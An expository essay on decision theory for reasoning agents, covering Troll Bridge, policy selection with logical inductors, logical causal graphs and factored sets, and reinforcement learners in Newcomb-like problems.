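An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent is certain of everything its logic can prove, and it follows these rules:

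1. If it gives crossing probability zero, it crosses.
2. If it gives not crossing probability zero, it doesn't cross.
3. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stays off the bridge in a tie.

Rules 1 and 2 are versions of Slepnev's chicken rule. They ensure that an agent with consistent logic never has to divide by zero. The troll counts crossing by rule 1 as dumb, so he blows up the bridge only in that case.

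Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L has a proof, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever has a proof, so given that it crosses, it expects −10. Not crossing is worth 0, so rule 3 would have kept it off the bridge.
3. It must therefore have crossed by rule 1.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so the payoff is −10.
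5. So if L has a proof, L is true.

Löb's theorem then gives a proof of L itself. The agent becomes certain that crossing would yield −10, so it wades through the stream. Rule 1 doesn't prevent this. To prove that it won't cross, the agent would have to prove that rule 1 won't apply, which requires proving that its own logic is consistent, and it can't do that.

The size of the danger hardly matters, since the argument would still hold if the explosion's penalty were only 0.000001. Eve, who worried about cosmic rays, took the $100 as long as she thought there was a slight chance that she was disposed to take it, but the agent at the bridge refuses to cross however confident it is that its reasoning is sound.

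Changing the rule for ties doesn't help. If the agent crosses in a tie, a troll who also punishes crossing in a tie produces the same result. Random exploration doesn't help either, because a troll can treat that as a dumb reason too. According to *Troll Bridge*, which leaves out the proof for this case, an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument and stops. Once L is a theorem, the price of "the agent crosses and receives 10" has to fall to zero, and the conditional expectation falls to −10 with it, whatever happened on earlier crossings.

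A simple learning agent that never reasons about proofs can do better than the logical agent, which fails whatever it believed at first. If the troll punishes exploration, a learning agent that starts out pessimistic stays off the bridge, but one that starts out optimistic crosses on the first day and keeps crossing.

### Whether the agent is right to refuse

Since the agent is certain the bridge will explode, it is right to refuse to cross. A reader of *Troll Bridge* argues that the certainty is reasonable too, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. In that version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Such an agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. But a logic of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would explode and the agent should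 stay off it.

*Troll Bridge* accepts part of this. An agent that needs proof can't establish that the bridge is safe, so it is right not to cross. But the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure. It also reasons as though crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The reply to the reader compares the bridge to chess. To judge a move, a player has to work out what would follow from it without assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise she may reject the move because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because she rejects it. The reader answers that the bridge is a rare case in which an agent can prove, before it has thought through the consequences, that it would be insane to act, and asks for a similar case in chess. *Troll Bridge* gives no such case, and concedes that they may be rare and that the problem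 may be too hard.

The reader's defence is much weaker for an agent that deals in probabilities. If it is 99% confident that its logic is sound, and an explosion would cost 0.000001, crossing should be worth about

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 9.9

and no ordinary attitude to risk would make it refuse.

The agent might do better by not looking for the proof, or by giving proofs less than full weight. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the second idea interesting but unprincipled. Following logic more strictly normally protects an agent from losing bets, and the theory of belief gives no reason for this agent to make an exception for this one theorem.

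### Letting two kinds of expectation come apart

The paper's own proposal keeps the agent's beliefs strict but has the agent choose using a separate set of expectations about what each act would lead to. These must agree with its conditional expectations in situations that really arise, but may differ in merely hypothetical ones.

Suppose both sets of expectations assign 10 to crossing and 0 to not crossing. If L had a proof, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the separate expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked better, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. L would be false, so the step from "L has a proof" to "L is true" fails and Löb's theorem does not apply. Since no proof of L is found, the two expectations never differ, and a bookmaker cannot exploit a difference between them.

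A troll could also punish any agent whose two expectations would differ. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* answers that such a troll would blow up the bridge for everyone who doesn't reason evidentially, and evidential agents don't cross anyway. Since nobody could cross safely, refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

The difficulty is finding rules that make the two sets of expectations agree when they should. If the rules are too loose, the agent may never learn that a prediction depends on its choice. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* illustrates this with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and $10 or nothing in the big one. Some traders think the contents of the big box don't depend on the act, so two-boxing always pays $1 more. Others think one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. Suppose the agent one-boxes and finds $10. If the traders who believe in fixed contents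 dominate the market, the price of what two-boxing would have paid moves to $11, and the traders who said $1 seem to lose their money even though they were right.

With an ordinary conditional bet, they would have got their stake back. So the agent seems to need bets that are refunded when it doesn't take the act, but whose prices don't collapse when someone proves L. Such bets require giving up the rule that P(B | A) equals P(A and B) / P(A), even when A has positive probability. The approach would then lose its main attraction, which was that it needed only conditional probability. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doesn't construct such bets.

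### Knowing too much

Conditioning has another weakness when the agent has worked out a logical fact that a predictor has not. Suppose a bit depends on a digit of π. The agent knows the bit, but the predictor gives each value a probability of one half. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would take the $5 if the bit were 0. If the predictor is otherwise excellent, the possible policies are worth the following:

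| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that conditions on its act always takes the $10. If it knows the bit is 0, it can't get the $100, and the $10 bill is worth more. If it knows the bit is 1, its act no longer affects what the predictor thinks it would do on 0. It averages $10 when it could have averaged $57.50. This predictor may be powerful enough to foresee exploration, so exploration isn't the cause of the loss.

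Poker players face the same problem. If a player bets heavily only when she has good cards, her opponents soon learn that a heavy bet means good cards. She does better if she also bets heavily on some bad hands, although each of those bets looks foolish once she has seen her cards.

With an ordinary coin, an updateless agent deals with this by going back to the probabilities it had before it saw the coin and choosing the policy that looked best then. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its probabilities on a given day don't come from conditioning a fixed initial distribution on what it has learned since. The agent is also unstable, because before it works out the digit, it would prefer a different decision rule that commits it to taking the $5 on 0.

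### Choosing a policy from an earlier state

*Predictable Exploration* first considers letting other agents foresee when the agent will explore, so that they respond to an explored act as they would to a deliberate one. But if the agent's inductor can also foresee exploration, its probabilities conditional on the other acts are unreliable again. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates also invites its opponent to defect.

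Its remedy, which *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops, is to choose early and act late:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use its prices to choose a policy, meaning a program that takes a later set of prices and returns an act. Occasionally explore a policy that doesn't look best.
3. Run the inductor for much longer.
4. Feed the later prices into the policy and do what it returns.

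Exploration is now unpredictable to the early inductor, which needs evidence about every policy. But anyone who computes for longer can predict it, so a predictor responds to an explored policy as she would to any other. The early inductor is also uncertain about the digit of π, so it assigns probability one half to each value of the bit, compares the four averages, and chooses the policy worth $57.50.

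The method also works when an agent is powerful enough to compute its predictor's forecast. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that computes the forecast before choosing knows what the box contains, so it two-boxes, and the predictor expects that. The early inductor can't yet compute the forecast, but it can learn that the forecast will match the policy. It therefore chooses to one-box, as long as the predictor has time to reproduce that choice.

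The prisoner's dilemma is less settled. *Predictable Exploration* suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. Two such players push each other's probabilities up until both almost always cooperate. But a shrewd opponent can gain by cooperating slightly less than NicerBot does, or refuse to cooperate until NicerBot becomes more generous.

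*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls its own method "a dirty trick". The method's success depends on how early the agent chooses its policy, and the paper gives no principle for deciding that. If the agent chooses too early, its probabilities are still nonsense, but if it waits too long, it already knows the fact it needed to ignore. In one example, a creator builds an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do. The agent should choose its policy before it can tell that it exists, but it may be able to tell from the start, through axioms about itself or data from its senses.

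On this view, each stage of an agent's reasoning gives a different answer about what depends on the agent's choice. No stage is marked as the correct one, so there is no single right answer.

The method also doesn't get the agent across the bridge. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches a proof, which its author had not checked in detail, that the early inductor will eventually find the argument about L. Choosing earlier only delays this, as long as the early inductor gets more time as the days go on.

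Later work still looks for a better starting point. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* considers an inductor that would answer questions from its future self with a procedure instead of a stored list of probabilities. The procedure could spend longer on harder questions, such as the parity of a far-off digit of π. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would keep their properties over time, and study several updateless theories. Their work bears on the worry that an agent would want to replace its own decision rule, but an agent with a stable rule still needs a source for its early probabilities.

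An agent also has a reason not to settle everything early. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) argues that updateless policies are good for exploiting coordination that already exists, but don't help to establish it among agents that hadn't thought about each other. To establish it, an agent has to start letting the result of some new computation influence its policy, and it probably loses some of the advantages of being updateless by doing so. An agent that meets a copy its early inductor didn't account for would have to do this before it could cooperate.

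## Third approach: infer a causal graph among logical facts

An agent that conditions on its own output doesn't distinguish what the output explains from what merely correlates with it. But some logical facts seem to explain others. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, she forecasts one-boxing because the program returns "one-box", and few people would say the program returns "one-box" because she forecasts it. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) gives an example from pure mathematics. There are exactly two cases in which a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. Simple sums such as 3 + 2 = 5 help explain why there are exactly two such cases, but the number of cases doesn't explain the sums.

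The essay proposes to find these explanatory links the way causal discovery finds physical causes, from patterns of conditional independence. A program's output is fixed, so it provides no statistics to analyse. But an agent that hasn't computed the output can assign it a probability, as it does the predictor's forecast, and the two can be dependent or independent under the agent's probability distribution. A limited agent needs a joint distribution over logical facts anyway, because it has to act before it has worked everything out. If that distribution has the kind of independence pattern that rain, a sprinkler and a wet lawn produce, a logical causal graph is a compact way of describing it. The agent then doesn't have to believe that one theorem somehow influences another, and FDT gets the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares had to take as given.

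### Guess, test, revise

*Operationalizing FDT* gives this procedure:

1. List the logical facts of interest and guess which arrows connect them.
2. Work out which facts should be independent, given which others, if the guess is right. Compare this with the agent's actual probabilities.
3. If they don't match, revise the graph and test it again.

Suppose an agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against another program. It gives probability 0.41 to both programs cooperating, 0.41 to both defecting, and 0.09 to each of the two mismatched outcomes. Each program therefore cooperates with probability 0.5, and if their outputs were independent, both would cooperate with probability 0.25, not 0.41. So the agent guesses that the causal graph has an arrow from its own output to its opponent's.

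It then notices that both programs begin by calling the same routine, which classifies the game as friendly or hostile. The agent thinks each classification equally likely. It expects each program to cooperate 90% of the time in a friendly game and 10% of the time in a hostile one. It also thinks that once it knew the classification, learning one program's move would tell it nothing more about the other's. These beliefs account for the original figure:

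0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

So the agent removes the arrow between the two outputs and draws arrows to both of them from the classification. This changes FDT's recommendation from cooperating to defecting, because equation (4) lets only things downstream of the agent's output vary with it. An agent that instead conditions on its output finds that *p* is 0.82 and *q* is 0.18, and cooperates whichever graph is right.

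### Forgetting what one knows

The test works only while the agent's probabilities are well away from 0 and 1, because a fact the agent is certain of is a constant to it, and a constant is independent of everything. An agent that has already worked out the predictor's forecast will find no connection between the forecast and its own output.

*Operationalizing FDT* therefore requires some way for the agent to forget logical facts. The paper gives no definite method, but suggests that the agent might return to an earlier state of its world model or erase the arguments from which it learned the fact. If the world model is a logical inductor, the agent can go back to its prices on a day when the facts in question were still uncertain and look for independences in those prices.

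Going back to an earlier day also removes knowledge that the agent needs. Suppose it computed its own output on day 50 and read the predictor's source code on day 60. On day 49 it was still unsure of its output, but it didn't know how the predictor worked, so its probabilities might show no dependence. By day 60 it knew how the predictor worked, but it also knew its output. The test requires a day when the agent knows the first and is unsure of the second, and there was no such day. Even when there are suitable days, the graphs they produce may differ, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day.

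Erasing particular arguments is more precise, but the agent may be able to rederive what it erased. An agent that forgets that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 but remembers that 6288 + 1049 = 7337 can recover the first sum by subtracting one. To stay uncertain, it has to erase everything that would quickly lead back to the answer, while still remembering that two distant calculators are both computing it. To decide what to erase, the agent needs a good idea of which facts are connected, which is what it was building the graph to learn.

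### Shared structure in proofs

*Operationalizing FDT* also suggests a source of independence facts that doesn't require forgetting. Roughly, two facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs have parts in common. Write L(A) for the length of the shortest proof of A. The amount that A and B share is

L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B)

If the shortest proof of A takes 1,000 bits, the shortest proof of B takes 1,200, and the shortest proof of both together takes 1,500, the two proofs share 700 bits. If the joint proof took 2,200 bits, the proofs would share nothing, and A and B would count as independent.

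To infer a graph, the agent also needs to measure conditional independence, which it can do by letting every proof assume some further fact C. Suppose C takes 700 bits to prove. With C assumed, proving A takes 300 bits, proving B takes 500, and proving both together takes 800. Since 800 is the sum of the separate lengths, A and B share nothing given C, so C accounts for the whole connection between them.

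This measure can distinguish between equally accurate predictors. Suppose proving what the agent's function returns takes 1,000 bits. One predictor runs the function and adds a few steps of her own, so proving her forecast takes 1,100 bits. That proof contains the shorter one, so a joint proof also takes about 1,100 bits, and the two facts share 1,000. Another predictor uses a short rule based on eye colour, so proving her forecast takes perhaps 50 bits. The joint proof then takes 1,050 bits, so the two facts share nothing and the agent draws no arrow.

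People are often confident of mathematical claims that nobody has proved, so the essay proposes replacing proofs with heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without establishing it. The measure would then apply more widely, but it would need a standard for when a heuristic argument is good enough to count, and the essay doesn't provide one. Its author also hadn't checked whether the resulting graphs match intuitions about which facts explain which.

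A reader objected that the measure can detect only positive dependence. Facts can also be negatively dependent, so that each makes the other less likely, but having a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Writing the two proofs one after the other proves both facts, so the joint proof need never be longer than the two combined, apart from a few bits of punctuation. The shared amount therefore never falls noticeably below zero.

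The measure still detects some negative dependence. If an opponent always does the opposite of what the agent does, the proofs of "the agent cooperates" and "the opponent defects" share most of their length. This is enough for a causal graph, because its arrows show only that the two outputs are connected, not whether the connection is positive or negative. The objection is stronger when one true fact is evidence against another. Suppose the agent knows that exactly 10 of 100 programs cooperate. Each program has a 10% chance of cooperating, but once the agent learns that one does, the chance for each of the others falls to 9 in 99, or about 9.1%. If two of the programs do cooperate, the separate proofs of this may share nothing, in which case the measure treats the two facts as independent. Heuristic arguments might do better, because an argument for one fact could be a reason to doubt the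 other.

Even a correct graph wouldn't give the agent *p* and *q*. The agent can't convert seven hundred shared bits into a probability that the opponent cooperates, so it also needs a joint distribution over the facts in the graph. If it already knows those facts, it has to forget them after all to construct that distribution.

### Causes of single objects

The measure of shared proof adapts an idea that Janzing and Schölkopf developed for physical objects in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008). Ordinary causal discovery needs repeated observations, but people often infer causes from a single case. A teacher who finds the same unusual paragraph in two essays concludes that one student copied from the other, or that both copied from somewhere else.

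Janzing and Schölkopf describe each object as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Two strings share

K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

bits of information, where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. If this is well above zero, one object influenced the other or something else influenced both. Their "algorithmic Markov condition" extends the idea to graphs. Given the most compressed description of an object's direct causes, the object should share no further information with anything that isn't one of its effects. They prove that this holds whenever a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an independent input of its own. They also prove that the usual rules for reading independences off a causal graph carry over. An account of shared proofs would need a theorem of the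 same kind, and Janzing and Schölkopf's work suggests what it would look like.

Their measure doesn't work for logical facts as it stands. They imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, beginning 110010010000111111. The digits are those of π, which a short program can produce, so the match could easily be a coincidence even if the two never communicated. Likewise, the calculators that both show 7336 share hardly any information in this sense, which correctly implies that they need no common cause. But FDT is concerned with exactly this kind of agreement. Measuring proofs helps because the working may be long even when the answer is short. However, the agent has to count the proof's actual length, not its compressed length. The instruction "search for the first proof of A" is about as short as A itself, so every proof would compress to almost nothing.

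Janzing and Schölkopf also point out that how much information two things share depends on what background knowledge one assumes. The genomes of two unrelated people have much in common because both people are human. To find out whether two people are related, a geneticist has to set aside what all human genomes share. Similarly, any two proofs about programs in one language rely on the same facts about that language, so unless those facts are set aside, every program would seem to depend on every other.

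This is especially awkward for an agent that meets a stranger who reasons much as it does. Their proofs may overlap mainly in general principles about how to compare options. The stranger's choice is independent of the agent's own if the agent treats those principles as background, and dependent if it doesn't. The measure doesn't determine which principles belong to the background, or how much overlap is enough to matter. Janzing and Schölkopf leave the cut-off open, and compare it to the equally arbitrary cut-off in a statistical test.

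No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program that turns x into y doesn't show that they share information, because an equally short undiscovered program may produce y without x. Shortest proofs are easier in principle, because an agent that has a proof can check whether any shorter string is also a proof. But there are far too many strings to check, so in practice the agent can compare only the proofs it has. Two of those might use the same lemma even though there are shorter proofs that have nothing in common.

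The agent can also miss real connections. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of an encrypted text. The text depends on the original, but if cryptographers are right about the security of some ciphers, no efficient test could reveal this dependence to someone without the key. An opponent whose code is a scrambled copy of the agent's could likewise look unrelated to the agent.

### Which way the arrows point

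As in ordinary causal discovery, even perfect knowledge of the independences may not settle the graph. Let C be what the agent's function returns, A the act the agent performs, and B the predictor's forecast. Suppose that A and B are related but become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit:

- C explains both A and B.
- A explains C, which explains B.
- B explains C, which explains A.

FDT recommends one-boxing with the first graph. With the last graph, the forecast is upstream of the function's output, so setting that output doesn't change the forecast, and FDT recommends two-boxing. The independences the agent has found fit both graphs equally well.

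*Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges this problem but argues that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one fact doesn't explain another, some further fact will probably show it. Suppose the agent learns that the predictor's program has a bug that reverses her forecast if a certain large number is prime. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, and regards this as unrelated to what its own function returns. If the agent then learned that the predictor had forecast two-boxing, the two would become related, because the function could return "one-box" only if the number were prime. This is the same pattern as the rain and the sprinkler, and it suggests that arrows run from both the function and the number to the forecast.

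This is a reasonable hope for a detailed model of the world, but it is less reassuring for an agent considering a few facts about an opponent it has just met. The essay also gives a more philosophical answer, that conditional independence is the only part of causality its author cares about. But if two graphs imply the same independences and lead to different acts, the agent still has to choose between them.

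Janzing and Schölkopf offer another way to find the direction of causation. Suppose a switch is up or down with equal probability, and a noisy meter reads around one value when it is up and around another when it is down. A chart of all the readings has two humps. If the switch causes the readings, how often it is up is unrelated to how the meter responds. If the readings caused the switch, the rule that set the switch would have to fit the position and width of the humps exactly. Descriptions of the readings and of the rule would then contain the same numbers, which Janzing and Schölkopf take as grounds for rejecting that direction.

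An agent could look for such coincidences in its own probabilities. But Janzing and Schölkopf note that the probabilities of a two-valued variable take very little to describe, and a choice between one box and two is a two-valued variable. They also suggest that computing time may carry information about direction, and cite a model in which it is easy to compute the effect from the cause but very hard to compute the cause from the effect. This seems promising for logical facts, which differ in how much work they take to derive. However, with limited computing time, x need not give as much information about y as y gives about x, so their existing theorems no longer apply. They leave such a theory to future work.

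### Factored sets

Logical facts are often exact functions of one another. For example, if the agent knows its own output and whether its opponent matched it, it also knows the opponent's output. Pearl's methods lack tools for inferring the order of such variables from observation alone, and they require someone to choose the variables beforehand. Garrabrant tries to remove both limitations in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021).

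Garrabrant starts with a finite set of possible worlds. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, such as those in which the agent cooperates and those in which it defects. A factorization is a set of variables for which every combination of values fits exactly one world. These variables, called factors, act as independent sources that determine every other variable. A variable's "history" is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors, and one comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. He proves that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent, and that the same is true given a further variable.

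This can reveal an order between two facts without a third fact. Suppose an agent has the following probabilities for itself and an opponent.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Agent defects | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The opponent matches the agent 80% of the time, whether the agent cooperates (0.24 out of 0.30) or defects (0.56 out of 0.70). Matching is therefore independent of the agent's output but not of the opponent's, since the two match 63% of the time when the opponent cooperates and 90% when it defects.

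The opponent's output and whether the two outputs match together determine the agent's output. So every factor in the history of the agent's output is also in the history of at least one of those two variables. None of these factors is in the history of matching, because matching is independent of the agent's output. They are therefore all in the history of the opponent's output, which means the agent's output comes before the opponent's. Ordinary causal discovery could not order two correlated variables this way without further information.

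The inference is fragile, however. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, as in an earlier example, matching is independent of both outputs. No factorization can account for both independences, so at least one must be a numerical accident, and the agent can't tell which from the probabilities. The inference may also be circular. If the agent arrived at 80% by picturing the opponent as an imperfect copy of itself, it had already assumed the direction it then inferred.

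Garrabrant's framework also explains why some counterfactual questions are unclear. He imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and colour chosen independently. The symbol is "bleen" if it is blue and 0, or green and 1. It is clear what it would mean for the symbol to have been another colour, but not what it would mean for a bleen symbol not to have been bleen, because either its colour or its number might have been different. Similarly, the opponent could have acted differently because the agent's output was different or because the opponent's action failed to match that output.

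He also offers a test for whether an agent may treat an observed fact as settled. The agent's choice must share no factor with that fact, and must make no difference to anything the agent cares about if the fact doesn't hold. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the million but may not treat it as settled, because the contents depend on its choice. A test like this could help an agent decide which known facts to forget, if it already has the factors.

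Finding the factors is hard. Four yes-or-no facts produce 16 possible worlds, and by Garrabrant's count a set of that size has 181,880,899,201 factorizations. The correct model may also have more worlds than the agent can tell apart. Garrabrant doesn't know whether any algorithm can always decide if a list of independences implies a given order. His main results also require a finite set of worlds, which an agent has if it considers only a short list of facts. But those worlds must include impossible ones, such as a world where the agent's function returns something it doesn't return, so the agent still needs to be uncertain about logical facts before it can apply the method.

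*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) offers a related alternative to causal graphs that represents both probabilistic and deterministic relations, at every level of abstraction. This would be useful when a predictor knows only a summary of the agent's code, such as that the agent usually cooperates with programs like itself. An ordinary causal graph has no natural way to include both the code and the summary, since the code completely determines the summary.

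### The first step

*Operationalizing FDT* says that its first step, the initial guess at a graph, rests on intuition, and that a proper formalization would do without it. An agent could in principle skip the guess and test every graph. Even ten facts allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, but algorithms for ordinary causal discovery can avoid checking them all. Choosing which facts to include is harder to automate. In the example of the two programs, adding the shared classification routine reversed FDT's advice, and an agent that had never thought of the routine would have been satisfied with its first graph.

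People also have to use intuition to judge the resulting graph. No experiment can distinguish between two logical graphs that fit the same independences, because nobody can make a function return something else everywhere at once. The essay checks the proof-sharing method by comparing its graphs with intuitions about what explains what. Those intuitions are clear for a predictor who runs the agent's code, but people disagree about a stranger who merely reasons in a similar way. The method is unlikely to settle that disagreement, because people can check its results only against their intuitions.

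## Fourth approach: learn from the results of past choices

An agent can check its choices against what it earns, whereas people can check a logical graph only against their intuitions. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, with a predictor who correctly predicts 99% of its choices. If it records its winnings, it will find that one-boxing pays about $990,000 a day on average and two-boxing about $11,000, and it can then keep one-boxing without knowing why the money is there.

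The averages reflect whatever connects the prediction to the act. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, one-boxing has the higher average. If she bases her prediction on eye colour and the agent has blue eyes, two-boxing averages $1,000 more. The agent doesn't have to find out which predictor it faces. It also never has to imagine its program returning an output that it doesn't return, because it compares only things that have happened.

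In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might acquire their graphs in a similar way. He thinks perhaps no single graph works in every case. Designers could instead have agents use standard machine learning to learn which graphs earn the most in a range of typical situations. Such a graph might not match anyone's idea of what explains what, but it would have a record of success. He still thinks it would be more satisfying to have an account of how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible.

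Simple learners can handle the easy cases. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The paper adds that what such an agent learns depends crucially on what the designer rewards and how.

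The source of the reward matters most when a person assigns it. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each act. The agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, its own and the overseer's. If the overseer follows CDT and, before she sees the agent's choice, estimates how likely the opaque box is to be full, she always scores two-boxing higher. An agent trained on her scores learns to two-box, even if one-boxers always get more money.

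### When the predictor forecasts a policy

Even when the reward is the money itself, the averages can mislead an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the agent one-boxes 90% of the time, and the predictor knows this percentage but can't foresee any particular choice. Each day she randomly forecasts one-boxing with 90% probability, so the opaque box is full on 90% of days, whichever choice the agent makes that day. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $901,000.

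The agent concludes that two-boxing is better and begins to two-box more often. As its odds change, so do the predictor's.

| Agent's chance of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | $0 if it tried | $1,000 | $1,000 |

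Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in every row, so a learner that keeps its averages up to date moves down the table, two-boxing more and more often. Each percentage point it shifts toward two-boxing lowers its average winnings by $9,990 a day. It estimates the payoff of each act correctly, but it ends up with $1,000 a day, when always one-boxing would have earned it $1,000,000 a day.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A company tests a self-driving car by randomly choosing a careful or an aggressive driving style each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and the careful days turn out better. The company then makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they cut in front of the company's cars, and journeys take much longer than the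 trial suggested.

Bell and colleagues recognise that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy. If the agent can't randomise unpredictably, this is an ordinary problem for a reinforcement learner, whose average rewards favour one-boxing. They consider the version where the predictor foresees only the probability of each choice more realistic for AI systems, because such a system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code can work out those probabilities.

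### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate of each act's reward and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate and such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be "strongly ratifiable". This means that no available act brings more reward than the acts the policy selects, given that the agent follows the policy.

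Their version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent that the predictor expects to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that the predictor expects to two-box gets 5 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only the opaque one. It is also the only strongly ratifiable policy, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

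This result doesn't apply to a learner that stops exploring, because it needs accurate estimates only for the acts it still takes. It can settle on any policy that always takes the same act, including one-boxing. But whether it one-boxes depends on what it happened to be doing when it stopped exploring.

The theorem also allows for a learner that never settles. One such learner keeps a single lifetime average of its payoffs for each act, explores more and more rarely, and faces a predictor who foresees its deliberate choices but not its exploration. It starts out one-boxing and gets $1,000,000 a day. When it explores two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000, so it switches. The next day it two-boxes deliberately and gets $1,000, which pulls its average for two-boxing down to $501,000, so it switches back. It then has to explore two-boxing about a thousand times before that average rises above $1,000,000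 again. The learner keeps switching forever, but it one-boxes on almost every day.

The market-based agent of the second approach ended up two-boxing against the same kind of predictor. The cruder learner does better because it doesn't distinguish two-boxing when the predictor expects one-boxing from two-boxing when she expects two-boxing. But this method is unreliable, since the same learner would have kept two-boxing if it had started out two-boxing.

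Copies raise a similar difficulty even when nobody is tempted to defect. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which an agent and its opponent each choose *a* or *b*. Both get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The opponent draws its choice from the agent's own policy. Always choosing *a* is best, but always choosing *b* is also ratifiable, because an agent that tries *a* once still faces an opponent choosing *b* and gets nothing. A learner can therefore settle on always choosing *b* and get half the reward available.

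Learning the value of acts works well in other problems. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the agent is to choose each city, but not which one it will choose. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In simulations, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found this policy. But if the two cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever act it currently rates higher can't follow that policy, so it never settles.

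### Keeping score of policies

The agent could fix this by comparing whole policies, as the last column of the table suggests. It could one-box 90% of the time for a hundred days, then always one-box for another hundred, and compare its average daily income. The first policy would average about $900,000 a day, with a statistical error of about $30,000, and the second would earn exactly $1,000,000 a day, so a hundred days of each would usually be enough to show which earns more. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work by Albert and Heiner and by Oesterheld showed that learners of this kind come to favour the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

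This works only if the predictor responds to each new policy while the agent is trying it. If she goes by the agent's reputation over the past year, a hundred days of constant one-boxing will mostly measure her response to how the agent used to behave. There are also far more policies than acts. An agent that faces ten different situations with two acts in each has 1,024 policies even if it never randomises. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict a policy's reward from its description, so the agent wouldn't have to try every policy, but they say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

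An agent that already knows how the predictor works can compare policies without trying any. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy whose worst-case result is best. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and $10, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with a certain accuracy. The agent one-boxes when the accuracy is above 0.55, which is the correct threshold for these payoffs. But it is told the payoffs and the accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues write that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting.

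If the agent didn't know whether the forecast depended on its policy, choosing the policy with the best worst case would make it two-box. It would have to consider an environment where the predictor leaves the box empty regardless of the agent's policy. One-boxing would then guarantee nothing, while two-boxing would guarantee $1.

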